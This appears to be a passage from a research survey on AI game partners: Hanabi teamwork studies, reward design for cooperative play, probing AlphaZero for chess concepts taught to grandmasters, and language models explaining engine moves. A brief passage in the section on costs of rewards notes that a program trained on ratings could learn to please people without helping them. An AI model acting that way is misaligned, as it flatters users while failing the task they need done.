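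Other conventions depend on resemblance. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) uses a game in which one player hints at which card the other should choose, and the hint has no other effect on the game. People might hint with the card most similar to the target. Off-belief learning does badly here because it treats such hints as meaningless. A network that compares the features of hints and cards can discover similarity rules without data from human games. Still, some separately trained programs in the study fell into clusters, coordinating almost perfectly within their own cluster and almost never with programs from another, so similarity alone didn't determine which rule they learned.

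A program can also learn historical conventions after its main training, perhaps by studying a small set of human games, reading a description of them, as DeepSeek-R1 did, or watching its partner. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture. A partner that starts with literal hints can at least score reasonably well while it learns what the other player means.

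## What people accept in an AI partner, and rewards designed for it

People score higher in Hanabi with an other-play program than with an ordinary self-play one, but that doesn't show whether they like playing with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared an other-play program with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. People scored about the same with both but clearly preferred SmartBot. The researchers had expected people to score higher with the other-play program and to prefer it.

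### Similar scores, different opinions

The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with each program. They didn't know which program they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. After every game, participants rated statements about trust, teamwork and whether they understood the program's intentions. At the end, they compared the two programs.

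The difference in scores was far from significant (p = 0.71), but with so few players and such variable scores, the test could have missed a modest difference. The players' opinions differed much more clearly. They preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which program they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better Hanabi player. They had no clear preference on the question about mental effort. Some had found the other-play program undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

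Three participants expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though each had reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the other-play program. Over three games, one totaled 57 points with the other-play program versus 28 with SmartBot, another 68 versus 48, and the third 70 versus 35.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, describes some of the reasons people gave. One participant called SmartBot "dumb but workable", while thinking the other-play program's moves didn't fit together as teamwork. Another got a headache from the stress. Strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust most, especially when people couldn't see any immediate benefit.

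The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play program more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner. Experts also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Other-play instead prepares a program to play with partners that were also trained to cooperate with strangers.

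The study has limits besides its size. Participants rated their own experience, and most rated it highly. The two programs played with different decks, so luck affected the scores. The study also tested only one program of each kind, so it can't show that people generally prefer hand-written rules to learned play.

### A larger test with eight programs

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, addressed this last limit with 241 participants and eight Hanabi programs. Each participant played four games with one randomly chosen program and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. Participants then rated how well they and the program worked together, and the researchers summed six of the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

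People gave three programs trained by off-belief learning some of the highest ratings. People can therefore accept learned partners, at least when they begin from the literal content of hints. The other-play program and one trained by Any-Play received low ratings, although they scored best on average when paired with the other programs in the researchers' collection.

Participants rated SmartBot and the other-play program similarly this time. One possible reason is that fewer of them were experts, since novices had also rated the two similarly in 2021. Another is that most participants in the larger study didn't compare these two programs with each other.

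The researchers also looked for measurements, mostly from games between programs, that could predict the ratings. The table leaves out a program that moved at random.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How strongly the program's and its partner's successive actions are linked | 0.33 |
| Variety of the program's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself (learned programs only) | 0.23 |
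| Score with the human participants | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| How often it plays a card known to fit | 0.17 |
| Score with a wide range of other programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.20 |

The score with human participants only weakly predicted ratings, with a correlation of 0.20, so it accounts for about 4% of their variation. This was the case even though participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, on top of a fixed five dollars.

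The other correlations should be read cautiously. A measurement taken from games between programs has one value per program, so the table compares at most seven values for each such measurement, however many people gave ratings. Three of the seven programs came from off-belief learning, and anything those three have in common will tend to correlate with high ratings. The highest figure comes from a curved fit, so a stronger link between actions isn't always better.

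Participants could also press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable, which provided more direct evidence. The researchers gave no examples of such moves, to avoid influencing people. They checked how often the complaints involved *dominated* moves, which are worse than some other move whatever the partner does. In 43% of the complaints about a played card, the information available to the program was enough to show that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the complaints about a discard, it was enough to show that the card was playable.

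These mistakes seem to annoy people, but they don't fully explain the ratings. In games between programs, the other-play program played a card known not to fit on 1.2% of its moves, and two of the popular off-belief programs did so on 1.0%. More than half of the complaints about played cards were about other kinds of plays. A person may object to a move that only looks like a mistake, or to one that makes sense under a convention they don't know.

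### What questionnaires measure

Researchers often write their own questions about teamwork, which makes results hard to compare across studies. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires and tested one, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, in Hanabi and two other settings. People respond from 1 to 6 to 14 statements about their partner, including whether it was predictable and made its goals clear.

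In the Hanabi test, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a program called Piers, whose rules came from human play, and two with a learned program called Rainbow. On average, they rated the human partner 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The gap between the human partner and Piers was small compared with the variation among students, while Rainbow was far behind both.

Rainbow is a poor representative of learned partners, though, because it learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and programs trained with a single partner usually do badly with others. Its low rating is therefore compatible with the good ratings for off-belief learning.

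After the games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told the students whether their partner had been a person or a program. Knowing this couldn't have affected how the students played, but it could have affected how they judged a partner. This knowledge can't explain the difference between Piers and Rainbow, because the students knew that both were programs.

Scores on the scale also correlated with a separate rating of the partner's competence, at 0.84 for human partners and 0.67 for Rainbow. A partner may therefore get a low cooperativity rating because it communicates badly or because it seems to play badly. To separate these explanations, researchers need to look at the moves as well as the ratings.

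Researchers can also ask people whether they think their partner was human. Fukushima and colleagues report on a 2019 Hanabi experiment by Liang and colleagues that collected 246 completed surveys. Its main program chose hints by considering their implicature, which is what a listener would infer beyond the literal content. Among people paired with this program, 41% thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for a baseline program that chose hints by how much they reduced uncertainty.

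This suggests that people notice when a hint has a sensible purpose, but it doesn't show that they liked the program better. According to Siu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues reported only one significant difference from their survey questions, which was how often people took the program for human.

### When people want to lead

A partner's play also affects how people want to divide the work. In hand-and-brain chess, one player, the brain, names a type of piece, and the other, the hand, makes the move. The roles are normally fixed for the whole game, but Nargund and colleagues let 21 club players choose their role before every move, and Maia took the other.

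Before playing, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar or lower rating, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger one. They didn't know how strong Maia was. During the games, they chose the hand for 609 moves and the brain for 558. They usually kept the role they had, but switched on 405 moves.

In interviews, players said that being the hand narrowed their choices, which helped in openings and in positions with many possible moves. They often chose to be the brain when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or keep Maia from making a serious mistake. One player chose positions with an obvious move to test whether Maia would find it. Many felt that the brain had more control, although the hand makes the move.

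When short of time, two players chose opposite roles. One became the hand because the brain has to think about both the piece and what the partner will do with it. The other became the brain because Maia would then move quickly, even if the move wasn't the best one. A program that assigned roles by a fixed rule would suit only one of them.

Moves that followed a switch were worse, losing an average of 0.79 pawns according to Stockfish, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. Players may have switched when they were confused or already in trouble, so this doesn't show that switching caused the mistakes. Their eyes moved more widely over the board before a switch, which would fit with uncertainty about what to do.

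The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against computer opponents close to the player's own rating. Yet on scales from 0 to 6, players scored the partnership an average of only 3.0 for trust, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for cohesion. Winners scored it higher on all three, but only the difference in cohesion was statistically significant.

Maia's mistakes resemble those of people, but not every player accepted them. One player described its moves as "either reasonable or really, really stupid" and thought Maia could play well but sometimes chose not to. Another became convinced that it was making worse moves on purpose. People who know that club players blunder may still expect better from a computer. Nargund and colleagues had told the players that their partner was an AI, but not that it imitated people rated 1500.

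### Adding people's preferences to the reward

If a reward covers only the score, training has no reason to avoid a move that makes a partner give up, unless the partner's reaction lowers the score during training. A copy of the program never gets annoyed, and most human proxies don't either. Siu and colleagues therefore propose combining the score with other measurements. They don't train a program this way, but a simple version of such a reward for Hanabi could be

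reward = score − c₁ · D − c₂ · P

where D is the number of discarded cards that the program should have known were playable, P is the number of played cards it should have known wouldn't fit, and c₁ and c₂ set the size of the penalties. In 2021, the researchers had also suggested a filter that simply blocks obvious mistakes, which wouldn't require retraining.

The 2025 results give only a rough idea of how large the penalties should be. In a straight-line fit without the random program, an increase of one percentage point in discards of known playable cards goes with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating. But none of the seven programs in that fit made such discards on more than 0.5% of moves, so this figure extrapolates beyond the data. With the random program included, the drop is only 2.5 points. Both figures are also correlations, and a program that makes such discards may have other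 faults that annoy people.

In racing, designers did change a reward to encourage good conduct. Rewarding a program only for moving quickly around the track does not discourage it from pushing a rival off to gain time. When Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy for the racing game Gran Turismo, it rewarded progress but penalized collisions, with extra penalties for running into the car ahead and for unsporting contact. Penalizing all contact can make a driver too timid, so Sony AI also rewarded overtaking. The penalties evidently still allowed very strong driving. Four cars driven by Sophy lost a team event to leading human drivers in July 2021 but won the rematch that October.

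Collisions are easy for a game to detect, but a teammate's enjoyment isn't. In Honor of Kings, where teams of five fight for control of a map, Gao and colleagues at Tencent used the person's own achievements instead. They first estimated what a player would achieve with an ordinary program as a teammate, then rewarded a new program for improving on it:

human gain = the player's result with this program − the player's expected result with an ordinary one

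If a player normally contributes to 40% of the team's successful attacks and contributes to 55% with the new program, the gain is 15 percentage points. If the 40% baseline weren't subtracted, the program would also get credit for what a skilled player would have achieved anyway.

Gao and colleagues let people and programs tell each other what they intend to do next, such as attack a particular target. A program that receives such a message estimates whether following it would help the team, so the person has some influence but the program doesn't have to obey every time. The program's own messages make its plans easier to anticipate.

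### What such rewards can cost

Penalizing a dominated move does not reduce playing strength, because a better move was available whatever the partner did. Penalizing moves that only look bad can reduce it. Suppose an odd move in Hanabi leads to an expected score of 19.0 and a conventional move to 18.7. With a penalty of 0.5 for odd moves, the program compares 18.5 with 18.7 and plays the conventional one. If the odd move would not have bothered the partner, the team loses 0.3 points on average.

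The odd move might make the partner stop trusting the program's hints. If that lowers the score by a full point later in the game, the odd move is worth 18.0, and the conventional move is better even without a penalty. A program trained with partners who react as people do could learn this from the score alone. It would still need a separate reward for effects after the game, such as a person refusing to play with it again.

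Siu and colleagues think that a program should avoid moves that people would see as dominated, even if they are good in the long run. They compare such moves to AlphaGo's move 37. The spectators' surprise had no effect on AlphaGo's game, but a teammate might have stopped cooperating before the move helped the team.

However, players differ in what they see as a mistake. Experts and novices in the 2021 study rated the same other-play program very differently, so penalties based on the average player could leave experts dissatisfied. Preferences also vary between tasks. Siu and colleagues point out that people may like a varied partner in Hanabi but want a repetitive one in a factory. They doubt that researchers will find one reward that suits every kind of teamwork, since there was no strong predictor of people's ratings even in Hanabi, where partners can communicate so little.

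A program trained to earn good ratings could learn to please people without helping them. It might avoid every surprising move, let a teammate take the most enjoyable tasks, or follow a bad plan rather than disagree. The human-gain reward has a similar weakness if it measures the wrong thing. For example, a player's share of successful attacks can rise while the team loses.

People do not always score best with the partner they prefer. The three high scorers from 2021 might have scored 20 to 35 points less over three games if they had played only with their preferred partner. That estimate is probably too high, because these players stand out for their unusually good games with the other-play program. Still, among the five participants whose totals differed most between the two programs, four did better with the one people generally disliked.

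Whether those points are worth the frustration depends on what the person wants. Someone playing for fun has good reason to choose SmartBot, while someone who needs the best result may want to put up with the stranger partner. Siu and colleagues also suggest telling people about a strange move in advance and explaining it, so that the program can still make the move without losing its partner's trust.

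## Extracting concepts from a program and teaching them to people

Explaining a strange move in advance requires knowing the idea behind it. AlphaZero doesn't provide that idea, but researchers have searched the numbers inside its network for concepts that chess players already use, such as king safety. They have also looked for concepts that players may not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

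### Probing for human concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tested whether the network develops human concepts without ever seeing a human game. The researchers defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Others are scores for king safety or mobility from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine whose evaluation people wrote by hand. They also added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

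The main part of the network has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers called activations. For every concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations z:

predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A penalty on the weights w keeps most of them at zero. The probe is deliberately simple, so that it can't work out a complicated concept for itself. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. For concepts that can take many values, the score was

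r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, because if those probes score just as well, training the network has added nothing.

Probes for many concepts performed poorly until about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, then improved quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that, after that point, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and levelled off. Probes for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75. A second training run produced similar results. Early in training, material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's value, while king safety and mobility became important much later.

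In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off, its prediction was better for White than Stockfish's actual score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, whereas the activations in AlphaZero's network apparently already reflected it.

Other probes failed, especially those for pawn concepts. Threats were easiest to predict from the early layers and harder from later ones. The network may discard that information after using it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

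### Why a successful probe isn't proof of use

A probe can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. If a player who can capture a queen usually has a winning position, a probe could predict the capture fairly well from activations that represent only the advantage. A network can also represent information that doesn't affect its move. When Jiao and colleagues set Maia-2 to play like a beginner, their probes still detected threats that its moves didn't address.

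To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the move changes. Changing the board usually changes other things too. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may create combinations of activations that never occur in real positions and make the output meaningless.

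In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as open files. For each theme they found a direction, a list of weights like a probe's, and shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly along it. The policy then solved more puzzles on that theme. The gains were largest for the directions that had best identified their theme in a separate test. This is better evidence than a probe alone that AlphaZero uses these concepts, but it covers only themes that people had already named.

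### Finding a direction without a human label

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) start from AlphaZero's search to find concepts that nobody has named. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and, in practice, require that teaching it to another player helps that player solve a task.

They generated 1,308 games and kept 3,974 positions in which the final network preferred a different move from an earlier version 75 Elo points weaker. AlphaZero had therefore learned to prefer these moves late in training, when it was already very strong.

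In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several clearly worse ones. The researchers assume that some concept accounts for the preference. The preferred line might, for example, make White's pieces more active. If so, there should be a direction v that scores higher along the preferred line at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and at some step they were (5, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 8) in the worse one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives weighted sums of 5 and 1, so it meets the condition at that step. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

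Among the directions that meet the conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. As written, the conditions also allow a direction of all zeros, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum difference. Worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line add more conditions, but one position still provides far too few to determine 16,384 weights, and many of the resulting directions will mean nothing in any other position.

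### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. As examples of the concept, the researchers collect other positions in which the same direction scores higher along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a worse one. The student is the latest version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these examples. It trains on some of the examples by copying the final version's policy and is then tested on the rest.

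A weak pupil will learn something from almost any position paired with a strong player's answer, so the researchers also trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than it did on a concept's own examples. Fifty passes through a small set of those examples brought the pupil to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

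The second filter, for novelty, uses spectral analysis, which breaks a large table of numbers into independent directions. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through the network, then counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In layer 19, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The counts for the raw board positions were almost equal, at 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

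They next tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from a limited number of directions found in the human games, and then from the same number found in AlphaZero's:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if this was positive for every number of directions tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

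A concept can be novel in this sense even if people have already thought of it. Grandmasters may know a plan that seldom appears in a sample of 17,184 positions, perhaps because their opponents prevent it. In addition, the activations come from a network that learned only from AlphaZero's games, so they may distinguish more finely between the kinds of positions AlphaZero reaches than between other positions.

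### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked at home on a different selection of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the players had two hours to choose a move in each position and write down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions. In the third, they had two hours for new positions illustrating the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a position illustrated or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed faulty reasoning.

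| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn and weakening the position around Black's king, and then retreated to e3. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn's advance. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept in the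 first phase and two of four in the third.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept, but afterwards missed the program's move in a new one. The grandmaster had rejected that move because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

Some puzzles were poor tests of learning. The researchers didn't require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have favoured short tactical puzzles over slow plans. In one drawn endgame, several moves were equally good, but only AlphaZero's counted as correct. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, which a grandmaster called "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and left a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero assigns the same value to all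 drawing moves, and a player who learned to copy this one would win fewer games against people.

### What the improvement can show

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If it describes the variation among the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3 given these counts. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

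The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase, so the later ones weren't easier by design. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, they could still have been easier by chance. The players also had two hours' practice with this unusual kind of puzzle before the final test.

A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. With networks, the researchers compared training on a concept with training on random positions. They could have made the same comparison with people by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move and look for a quiet one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players are less open to such priming because they routinely look for hidden ideas. But even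 the networks trained on one concept's examples also improved in random positions.

The final test ruled out simple recall, since the positions were new. It was also stricter than a count of correct moves, because it checked the players' reasoning. It may have been too strict, because in the third phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

Understanding a concept should also include knowing when it doesn't apply. A player who has grasped the bishop manoeuvre should be able to recognise a similar position where provoking the pawn only helps Black. The study had no puzzles of this kind, and it didn't test the players again weeks later or examine their games. It is also hard to say what a player would have to understand, since Schut and colleagues concede that what a concept's examples have in common isn't immediately clear, even to them.

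### Go players after 2017

Evidence from Go covers many more players over years of real games. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free AlphaGo-style program appeared. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above the old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

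A natural experiment suggests that the programs, rather than other changes in those years, caused the improvement. Go players in the South Korean army had no access to the new software and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group.

Shin and colleagues (2023) asked whether players had also become more inventive. Their paper, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports much more innovation in the openings of human games from 2018 to 2021, and that this increase went together with better moves. One interpretation is that the programs freed players from old habits and led them to find good ideas of their own.

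However, a move can be new to human play and still be copied from a program. The opening is also where copying is easiest, because the same positions recur and players can study them at home. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver said that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during training, then replaced some of them with sequences that top players now study. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a similar program's, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions and passing them on.

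The army comparison can't show whether players copied the software's moves or understood them, because players without the software could neither copy its moves nor learn from them. The larger gains among younger players don't settle the question either, since younger players may memorise more easily, learn new ideas more readily or use the programs more. A player can follow a memorised corner sequence perfectly until the opponent departs from it. The moves after that would be much better evidence of understanding, but an average over all moves or a count of new openings doesn't isolate them.

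## Explaining strong moves in words

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw only positions and moves, and had to work out the ideas. Most players would prefer an explanation in words, but an engine outputs only moves and numbers. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with an engine but have lost the ability to explain why.

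Language models write fluently about chess but play it much less well than engines, so they may explain the wrong move. In test games reported in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), the general-purpose language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed at 2071 and 2201 on the Lichess rating scale. The median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2730. Several research teams have therefore tried to combine an engine's playing strength with a language model's ability to write explanations.

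### Four standards for an explanation

Suppose an engine recommends trading queens, and a language model generates the explanation that the trade ends the attack on the player's king. This explanation *sounds right* if chess players find it sensible. It is *true of the position* if the king is under attack and the trade ends that attack.

The explanation *reflects what the engine computed* if the attack is the reason the engine preferred the trade. The engine might instead have chosen the trade because its search found an endgame that wins a pawn ten moves later, in which case it would have recommended the trade even if the king were safe. Finally, the explanation *helps a person play* if people who read it get better results than people who don't. A true remark about the king is of little help to a reader who then mishandles the endgame.

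Researchers usually test only one or two of these standards, and a good result on one says little about the others.

### Turning an engine's plan into text

Cui and colleagues use the term strategy verbalisation for describing an engine's plan so that a player can carry it out. A complete plan includes a move for every position that could arise, which is too much to write down. If the solver of a puzzle makes three moves and the opponent has about 35 legal replies each time, there are about 1,225 lines (35 × 35). The researchers therefore keep only the engine's best move for the solver and its top three replies for the opponent, which leaves nine lines. A language model then writes a short description from this tree of moves.

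To test the description, the researchers give it to a player who tries to solve the puzzle. After the player's first move, they take the engine's top three replies, ask the player to answer each one, and continue from whichever position turned out worst for the player. They repeat this until the puzzle ends, so a player who can follow only the main line is likely to be caught out. The score converts Stockfish's evaluation of the final position into a chance of winning:

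score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

where c is the solver's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of three pawns gives a score of 0.75.

In the largest test, the players were OpenAI's language models o3, which was fairly strong at chess, and gpt-oss-120b, which was much weaker. They solved 100 Lichess puzzles. The table shows their average scores with texts that o3 wrote.

| What the player received besides the position | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
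|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the concepts in the puzzle | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text written from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text written from the engine's tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same kind of text after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The engine's tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| (Stockfish choosing every move) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Descriptions written from the tree gave both players most of the benefit of the tree. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is useful but loses some information. But after o3 had criticised and revised its descriptions for up to three rounds, they helped o3 as much as the tree did and helped gpt-oss-120b slightly more.

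Revision did harm when the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the texts. With these texts, o3 scored 0.795 before revision and 0.678 after. In one puzzle that leaves Black far ahead, the revised text gave the correct first move but said that Black was already lost.

Naming concepts helped much less. The names came from Lichess, whose users label puzzles with themes such as "fork". They didn't help o3, and gave gpt-oss-120b less than a third of the benefit it got from the tree. A label doesn't specify which piece should give the fork, or what to do if the opponent avoids it. When the models had to write a description from the labels alone, they guessed at the moves. In one puzzle, both recommended a capture with the queen, although the only legal capture was with the king. Text that o3 wrote from labels did help gpt-oss-120b, partly because o3 added its own move suggestions.

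The reader's skill also matters. In Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly, the engine's tree raised o3's score from 0.083 to only 0.453, even though the tree contained the moves it needed. The engine scored 0.651.

### Thirty students and a children's tactics book

Cui and colleagues also tested descriptions with 30 university students, most rated between beginner and strong club level on Chess.com. The puzzles came from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book that explains each solution in a sentence or two. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's explanation and ten with an unrevised description by o3. The text stayed on the screen throughout.

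| Player and test | No text | Book's text | o3's text | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Students, worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |
| o3, main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| o3, worst of three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. On the main line, o3's text closed more than half the gap between playing without help and playing perfectly. When the opponent could choose among three replies, the text closed only about a quarter of the gap.

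In that harder test, students did slightly better with the book's text, while o3 did better with its own. This is a little surprising, because o3 had written its descriptions from a tree with all three replies, while the book usually gave only the key idea. Perhaps an idea is easier to adapt than a list of moves. But the students' scores differed by only 0.018 between the two texts, which is small compared with the spread of about 0.12 in those scores, so the book's text may not have been better for them. o3 also got much more out of the texts than people did, which shows that testing explanations only on language models can be misleading.

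The experiment meets the fourth standard directly, because people played better with the text than without it. It doesn't show that they learned anything, since each text described the puzzle they were solving. The puzzles were also short and tactical, so a few lines of play cover most of what can happen. Explaining a quiet move whose benefit appears fifteen moves later would require a much larger tree.

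A description can help a student solve a puzzle even if part of it is false. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen for a knight on d5, then wins the queen back with a knight fork. o3's description recommended the right capture and explained the fork, but called the knight on d5 a pawn. A student who trusted the moves would still have solved the puzzle, but one who tried to make sense of the text might have been confused. A participant did complain about such errors.

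### Ideas that hold in other positions

A description of one puzzle is of little use in the next, so Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for explanations that carry over. Their method compares two moves and identifies a motif, which is something that becomes true after the better move but not after the other, such as "the opponent's king comes under pressure". They require each motif to be a short program that returns true or false for any position, so that it can be tested.

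The test uses 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative loses it. For each position, Stockfish plays on from both moves, producing 12 positions that keep the advantage (positives) and 12 that follow the weaker move (negatives). A language model sees four positives and four negatives, and the remaining 16 are used for testing.

A motif can separate these two groups for a trivial reason. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true after one move and false after the other but have nothing to do with who is better. The test therefore adds eight "nearby negatives", which are positions that follow the best move, as the positives do, but come after a later weak move that loses the advantage. The pawn is still on d6 in these positions, so the motif is true where it should be false.

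The generalisation score of a motif is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups it handles worst:

score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

If a motif is right on seven of the eight positives, six of the eight negatives and two of the eight nearby negatives, its score is 2/8, or 25%.

Language models did badly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. This was true of the examples but also of every nearby negative, so the motif scored zero.

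Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (for "binary properties"), first builds a stock of general motifs:

1. The language model proposes a motif as a program.
2. BinProp counts how often the motif is true in 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and in 100,000 that are bad. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, a gap of 56 points.
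3. BinProp keeps the motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat one already in stock. If it does, the motif with the larger gap stays.
4. The model sees the result and proposes another motif, for 100 rounds in all.

To explain a move, BinProp picks up to three motifs from the stock. It favours motifs that have a large gap and fit the eight example positions.

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
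|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of all eight models tested | 7.9% | 23.5% |

BinProp also raised the scores of all eight models in Go, where Fable 5 went from 15.9% to 31.4%.

These scores aren't percentages of correct answers. Flipping a coin for every position would score about 35% on average, while flipping once per group and using that answer for the whole group would average 12.5%. Real motifs behave more like the second case because the positions in a group resemble one another, so 29.6% is probably well above chance. It still means that a typical motif fails badly on at least one group.

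BinProp also had far more information than the directly prompted models, which were given only the example positions. Its feedback from earlier results may not matter much, since in shorter runs three of the four strongest models proposed better motifs without it, as long as the same filters applied. The check against the example positions was essential. When BinProp chose motifs by their gap alone, the model Qwen3.5 scored 17.8% with this check and 1.6% without it.

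### What titled players preferred

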